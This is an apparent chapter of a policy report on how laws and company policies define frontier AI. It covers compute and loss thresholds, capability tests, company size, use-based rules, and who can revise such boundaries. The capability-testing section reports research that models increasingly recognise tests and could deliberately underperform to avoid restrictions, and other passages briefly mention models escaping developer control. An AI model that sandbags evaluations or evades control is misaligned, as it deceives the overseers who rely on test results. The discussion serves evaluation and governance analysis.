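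How much this matters depends on whether the danger is relative or absolute. The leading developers also use the better methods, but they keep enlarging their training runs, so a compute threshold still covers them. That is enough if the concern is what the newest models might do for the first time. But a particular ability, such as giving a novice expert help with a weapon, is just as dangerous when a follower reaches it with a twenty-fifth of the compute.

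The number of models above any fixed threshold also grows over time. In February 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reported no known model above 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028, with a median of 81, and that between 103 and 306 would exceed 10^25, with a median of 165. It also forecast that the number added each year would grow. Computing is getting cheaper too. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling of performance per dollar about every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $70 million run would cost about $26 million three years later, and the threshold would exempt fewer small firms than its drafters intended.

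As methods improve, a training run of a given size produces a more capable model every year, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold, while the growing number of models is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler acknowledged that the right direction is not obvious. Officials had an easier choice with the old limits on supercomputers, because a machine of a given speed stayed about as dangerous while more people came to own one.

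### Measuring loss instead

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a way of expressing loss, and use it to inform shared safety standards. Companies could adopt common limits and agree not to pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Better training methods would not weaken such a limit as they would a compute limit, because loss measures the result of pretraining rather than what went into it.

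Pachocki also published the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain analyzed the figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year after February, roughly seven times as fast. The multiple ranges from four to ten depending on how one fits the trend, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

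If better methods caused most of that change, the threefold rate above is too slow for 2026, and compute thresholds are becoming outdated faster than assumed. gw (2026) gave a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, arguing that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research and a backlog of computing power in quick succession. If so, a compute count would capture part of the drop, and the pace need not last. Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. Choosing between these explanations would require the compute figure for each model. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly.

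Loss has a serious weakness as a boundary because it is only loosely linked to capability. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 is far more capable, so nearly all of the progress came after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Loss also dropped sharply in 2026, but METR found no matching break in two broad indexes of capability.

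This evidence also counts against Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pretraining compute. They gave that advice because in 2024 fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, and 14 percent in the largest typical case they knew of. Reinforcement learning has since become a large expense and a main source of new ability. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The laws in Europe and the American states were right to include later training in their compute totals.

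### Measured capability

The most detailed capability thresholds are in AI companies' voluntary safety policies, which specify the model abilities that require the companies to add safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 policy set one threshold at a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use CBRN weapons. It set a higher threshold at a model that could substantially help a state weapons program with moderate resources. OpenAI's 2025 framework set a threshold at a model that gave novices meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021.

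These are outcome tests, which compare what somebody could do with the model and without it. A chatbot that repeats a textbook therefore does not qualify. Two companies could test the same model and disagree, since one might compare it with a search engine and the other with an expert colleague.

The policies treat a model's ability to do AI research as a separate danger, because a model that speeds up its developer's research could bring other dangerous abilities sooner than anyone can prepare for them. Anthropic's 2025 policy set one threshold at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and the next at a dramatic acceleration, to roughly two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year. OpenAI's threshold was a model that helped as much as giving each of its researchers a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

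Nobody can test the CBRN thresholds directly, since that would mean letting people make a weapon. Testers instead use exam questions, harmless substitute tasks, and trials that compare people who have the model with people who don't. A model can do worse in these tests than in later use, because testers may prompt it badly or give it poor tools, and a user may find a better method months later. Heim and Koessler therefore wanted evaluators to fine-tune a model and improve it in other ways before judging what it could do.

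Models can also recognize tests. According to METR's *Notes*, three researchers used AI agents to examine 19 alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake. A model could therefore have the information it would need to do badly on a capability test on purpose, which matters if a high score triggers restrictions, though this finding does not show that any model has done so.

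Models also outgrow tests of AI research ability, and a score near the maximum shows only that the model is at least that good. METR (2026) found few high-quality tests of whether AI agents can improve training algorithms, and most of those either had no human result for comparison or had one from people given only 8 or 40 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities were becoming harder to measure as they grew.

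Scores can overstate ability as well. METR found in March 2026 that maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed a popular automated test. An agent may also solve textbook problems but be unable to improve the highly tuned methods that leading companies use. If a law set a capability threshold, someone would have to decide how far to trust the scores, and the choice of that person would matter more than the threshold's wording.

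### Who decides that a model has crossed the line

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the speed-up is observed or expected. The company said it relied on expected future models and its overall pace, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Five days earlier, METR had published an outside assessment based on access to internal data. It estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the speedup. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the findings. Anthropic's 2025 wording also specified a twofold increase, but relative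 to an earlier period, so METR's estimate could not settle whether the company had passed the line.

Readers could not check much of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors speed up. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say what kind of evidence was missing. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure which was right.

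A threshold based on expected progress lets a company act before a dangerous model exists. Compute thresholds do too, but a cloud provider can confirm a compute figure and has no comparable way to confirm what a company expects. Anthropic wrote the threshold, chose the evidence, declared the threshold met and decided what followed. Its incentives were also mixed, since a developer has reason to declare late to avoid expensive safeguards and reason to declare early to impress investors.

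Self-imposed thresholds can change too. The advocacy group ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation) says that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years, and that no law in force requires a developer's practices to be adequate to the risk. As a partial remedy, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers regular figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, and says the company will give outside evaluators access similar to what its own risk teams have. That would improve the evidence, but Anthropic would still be granting the access voluntarily.

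### Company size

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, proposes regulating large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. A law could apply, for example, to companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research and development.

Under this approach, officials would classify a handful of companies once a year instead of perhaps 81 models, and would not have to work out how much reinforcement learning a product had received. The approach also suits risks that do not come from any one model. A company can lose its training methods to a spy, or give an unreleased system too much control over the company's research, before it has a product that a model-based law would cover. The spending test works better here than the state laws' revenue test, which misses well-funded start-ups.

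Critics reply that the danger can come from small firms, and the efficiency figures make this a serious objection. If the compute needed for a given ability falls 27-fold in three years and computing becomes 2.7 times cheaper, a training run that cost $70 million would cost about $1 million. That excludes salaries, failed experiments and expertise, which are all expensive, but published research and distillation reduce those costs for later developers.

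A company-size test is even harder to apply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. A law on large companies can require a big developer to assess a model before publishing it, but would not cover most of the people who modify the model afterwards, because they are not large companies. Fine-tuning that uses less than 1 percent of the original compute would cost under $700,000 for a $70 million model, and often much less.

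Defenders of a size test can answer that the largest developers will probably reach a dangerous ability first. If so, duties on them give everyone else a warning and some time to prepare, perhaps two or three years at the rates above. This helps only if the developer notices the ability and reports it, and others use the time.

A proposal described in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, would create a self-regulatory organization, a private body under government supervision whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. It could write detailed testing rules without waiting for Congress. But the law creating it would still need one of the other measures to determine which companies are frontier developers.

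### Use

Ball and Ramakrishnan described the main debate in frontier policy as whether to regulate models or what people do with them. For some harms, use is the better measure. A tool that unfairly ranks job applicants harms them whether it took 10^20 or 10^26 operations to train, and Heim and Koessler agreed that rules on bias in hiring, education or public services should depend on the application and usually not on compute. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, likewise argued that policies against algorithmic discrimination concern a different group of systems and companies, and so need different criteria.

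A test based on declared use fails when the dangerous use is already a crime, because someone planning an attack will not declare it. A chatbot company can also prohibit weapons work in its terms without making the model any less able to help with it. The test also doesn't apply to a model that someone steals during training, or one that escapes its developer's control before release, because that model has no declared use yet. Laws that regulate uses and laws that regulate frontier models therefore mostly address different problems, and a country can sensibly have both.

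### Combining the measures

Heim and Koessler proposed compute as a first filter, after which tests of capability would determine what safeguards a model needs. They argued that a crude measure can justify light duties, such as notifying the government or running tests, but that heavier restrictions should depend on a measure closer to the actual risk. The European Union similarly uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to trigger a risk assessment for online platforms.

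*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds a third threshold to compute and capability, a limit on how much risk society will accept. It argues that the three have distinct functions and that compute should not directly decide any high-stakes question. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found compute attractive as a target, though not as the only one, because officials can define and verify it.

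A filter followed by tests can clear harmless models that the filter catches, but it can't catch dangerous models that the filter misses. Suppose a harmless model passes 10^26 operations. The tests show that it is harmless, and its developer can drop the extra safeguards. But if a developer uses current methods to build a dangerous model with 4 × 10^24 operations, the model never reaches the tests. Regulators can reduce this gap by lowering the threshold each year, but they would then have hundreds of models to process, which is practical only if the first duty is very light. The other remedy is to have another way to bring models under the rules, such as the European Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold. Designation works only if somebody tells the regulator about the model.

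The expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing California's 2024 bill reached a similar position. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) considered compute the most attractive cost-based measure, but thought it was best combined with other measures. They were wary of general thresholds based on characteristics of the developer, such as its size. They thought test results and a model's observed effects were promising triggers for safety rules, though difficult to use in practice.

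An analysis for the California State Assembly presents SB 53, the law that followed, as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations. The law does combine measures, but its second measure is revenue, not testing. Using revenue reduces the number of companies with heavy duties, but it doesn't help identify which models are dangerous. A rich company with a harmless model stays in the strictest tier, while a start-up with little revenue has only the lighter duties even if its model is dangerous.

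The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to base the definition on capability instead. Congress would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, to write a definition that covers the abilities these laws are meant to address and changes with the technology. This would take the decision away from developers. But the office would still have to know which companies to ask for their models, and the only evidence it can get before training ends is how much computing power and money each developer is using.

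## Who can move a category boundary, and how fast?

Any boundary around frontier AI will need revising, because compute figures and capability tests both go out of date. Laws on dangerous technologies differ widely in who can revise their boundaries. The table compares six arrangements. In the European one, the Commission adopts delegated acts, which change part of a law using a power granted by that law.

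| Arrangement | Who decides | On what evidence | How to challenge the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year review of the US organism list | The health and agriculture departments | Criteria in statute, expert advice, public comments | Comment on the proposal, then sue |
| Changes to the chemical treaty's schedules | Member governments | Criteria in the treaty, an evaluation by OPCW staff | Any member can object and force a decision by all of them |
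| Executive order | The president | None required | Sue, if the order exceeds the president's powers |
| EU delegated act | The European Commission | Technical change or comparable risk, with advice from national experts | Parliament or the Council can block it; companies can sometimes sue |
| California's yearly recommendations | The legislature, after a report from the Department of Technology | Scientific literature, other governments' thresholds, outside comments | Testify or lobby before the vote |
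| Classified federal benchmark | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Secret tests of hacking ability | No formal route |

The organism review is the most open to outsiders, but the law requires officials only to review the list, not to change it. Under the chemical treaty, a change that the Executive Council recommends takes effect unless a member objects within 90 days. If one objects, the change goes to the conference of all members, where two-thirds of those voting can adopt it, so a single government can delay a change but can't veto it.

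A president can act fastest. Trump's fentanyl order needed no vote, comment period or published evidence. But an order can't amend a statute, and the next president can revoke it, as happened to Biden's AI order after less than 15 months.

In California, a state agency advises on the definitions and the legislature decides whether to change them. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to report every year, starting by January 1, 2027, on whether the law's definitions of frontier models and developers are still appropriate. The department must consider whether a company could tell in advance that the law covers it, and whether outsiders could verify that. The legislature can ignore the advice, and acting on it would require a new bill, which usually takes most of a year.

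### The Commission's two powers

The AI Act lets the Commission change both the compute threshold and the Annex III list of high-risk uses. Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 97* page, the Commission consults experts from each member state, adopts the change and notifies the Parliament and the Council. Either can block the change within three months, or six if one of them asks for more time. Either can also withdraw the Commission's power to make these changes.

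The Commission has less freedom over Annex III than over the threshold. According to Springlex's *Article 7 Amendments to Annex III*, it can add a use only if the use falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. The risk condition resembles the 1948 clause on weapons "comparable in destructive effect", but the Act assigns the comparison to the Commission and lists factors to weigh, such as the harm a system has already caused and whether people can opt out of it. The Commission cannot add new areas. None of the eight fits chatbots sold as companions to lonely teenagers, so classifying them as high-risk would probably require a full amendment to the Act.

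The Act tells the Commission to keep the compute threshold up to date with technology, but lets it decide when a change is necessary. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission hadn't committed to one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

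### A threshold that few people can see

The classified benchmark comes from Trump's June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials. A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can offer the government up to 30 days' access before giving the model to other trusted partners. The order creates no rights that a court could enforce, so a developer who disagrees with the decision cannot appeal it, though it can decline to take part.

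The director could change the threshold overnight without most of the industry knowing. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reported that officials would share the threshold with developers only "as appropriate". The White House also declined to publish the framework that explains how companies take part, although the order doesn't classify it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

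According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining those capabilities or risks. The June order has no exception for open models. If Axios' sources are right, officials narrowed the category in a document that the public can't read.

Smaller laboratories were unhappy with the framework's secrecy, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published. A company that has read the rules can plan a release around them, while its competitors have to ask about each model. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as a de facto licensing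 system.

### How long changes have taken

The next table shows one case from each field, with the time between the first official sign that a boundary was wrong and the change that corrected it.

| Field | What was wrong | First official sign | Change | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms | Two *Brucella* species on the US list that officials thought they could remove | January 2016 | January 2025 | 9 years |
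| Chemicals | Novichok agents missing from Schedule 1 | March 2018 | June 2020 | 27 months |
| Computers | Actual performance up to twice as high or low as the MTOPS rating | 1997 | 2006 | About 9 years |
| AI | EU compute threshold of 10^25 in need of review | February 2026 | None by early December 2026 | Nearly 10 months so far |

The starting dates are debatable. Western governments knew about Novichoks by the 1990s, so the delay in the chemical case could be more than 20 years. The AI case is the weakest example of a failure. The main complaint is that the threshold covers too many models, and nobody has shown that it excluded a dangerous one.

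Four cases can't prove much, but they don't suggest that the formal procedure determines how fast a boundary moves. Changing the chemical treaty required the agreement of governments that included the one accused of the poisoning, yet the treaty changed faster than the list kept by two American agencies, which must by law review it every two years. The poisoning had put pressure on the treaty's members, while the researchers who wanted *Brucella* off the list had no comparable event to point to.

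Officials raised the MTOPS limit for computers about once a year but took nine years to replace MTOPS itself. Manufacturers had a clear interest in a higher limit, but a new formula required officials to agree on what the rule should measure, and it helped some companies more than others. AI officials should likewise expect replacing compute as the measure to take longer than changing the 10^25 threshold.

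Full legislation can also be quick when there is a deadline. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, took about eight months from proposal to law because the high-risk duties were about to begin. But postponing duties is easier than redrawing a boundary. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that they had mainly given the EU more time.

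### The Super Intelligence order

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order that renamed a category without changing its boundary. The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The lawyer Jennifer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that this applies to letters, websites, reports and other documents that aren't statutes, and that agencies don't have to rewrite existing regulations and contracts.

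Trump had tried out the name at the United Nations a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, "super intelligence" received 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes, and the order mentions no other consultation.

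The order defines Super Intelligence using the definition of artificial intelligence in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the U.S. Code, which is a machine-based system that works toward objectives set by people and makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" that affect real or virtual environments. This definition is broad enough to include an email spam filter. Trump's January 2025 order on AI, in the Federal Register (2025), used the same definition.

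In the industry, superintelligence usually has a much narrower meaning: a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning such systems six days before Trump signed his order, as Roll Call reported in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Developing it could bring up to 20 years in prison. In Washington, the word could therefore refer to either a spam filter or a system that the bill would ban.

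The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until November 28, to submit draft legislation with a federal definition of Super Intelligence and any changes to existing statutes. By early December there was no public sign of a proposal, though Kratsios may have submitted one that the White House has not released. On December 6, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still gave the borrowed definition as the order's own.

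Giella also describes resistance to the new term. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier model at or near actual superintelligence. Trump has called people who still use the old term "the enemy".

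Federal agencies have mostly complied, but not consistently. A State Department page presents Pax Silica, a program to secure the AI supply chain, as the department's flagship effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, and six of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their descriptions.

### Changing a name and changing legal scope

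A new name changes what a law covers only where the law relies on the name. Section 9401(3) has its own definition, so it covered the same systems on September 30 as on September 28. The Sanders and Casar bill has its own capability test, so it would not cover spam filters if Congress passed it.

The meaning of an undefined term is easier to change. Suppose a 2025 contract forbids a supplier to "develop superintelligence" without defining the phrase. The supplier makes scheduling software, which federal websites now call Super Intelligence. A court would probably read the contract as the parties understood it in 2025, but a customer who wanted to end it could argue that the supplier had breached it. The fentanyl order exploited a similar gap in section 282, the law on military help to the police.

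A category's scope can also change while its name stays the same, as happened each time officials raised the MTOPS limit for high-performance computers. Congress could similarly change the scope of "AI" by amending the definition in section 9401(3). If it limited the definition to systems that outperform human experts, every law and order that borrows it would stop covering ordinary software without being amended.

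### Flexible powers and fixed statutes

Speed is a strong argument for letting an agency move the boundary. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it falls by about a quarter during the Commission's three-month objection period. Over a delay as long as the one for Novichoks, it falls to about a twelfth. A nine-year delay at that rate would make any fixed compute threshold meaningless, although the rate may not hold that long. An agency can also hire people who can test models, while legislators have to rely on whoever briefs them.

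A bad definition can stay in a statute for a long time. The smallpox law that the government's biosecurity advisers criticized in 2006 was still in the U.S. Code more than 15 years later. But an agency with the power to act quickly may not use that power, as the two *Brucella* species and the European threshold show.

Fixed statutes have a clearer advantage when politicians want to stretch a category. Trump's fentanyl order did not change the crime of using a WMD. If Congress had let presidents add items to the definition, the order alone would have exposed dealers to a life sentence.

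Statutes offer less protection against lobbying. Opponents of California's SB 53 got its revenue threshold raised before it passed, but anyone could read the amendments, and the legislators who voted for the bill have to face voters. By contrast, three companies reviewed the draft of the White House framework, and the public can't tell what they asked for or whether they got it.

Courts limit how much power a legislature can delegate to regulators. EU law allows delegated acts to change only the "non-essential" parts of a law, and a company could argue that a threshold determining who has any systemic-risk duties is essential. In 2024, American courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so an agency's change to a definition is more likely to survive a court challenge if Congress has expressly authorized the agency to make it.

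Developers also need time to plan. A company may commit hundreds of millions of dollars to a training run months before it starts, and a lower threshold adopted halfway through could impose duties the company had not budgeted for. Bertuzzi sees the European threshold as an early test of whether the AI Act can adapt and still be predictable. A delegated act could ease that conflict by lowering the threshold only for training runs that begin after a stated date, but models already in training would then be exempt from the change.
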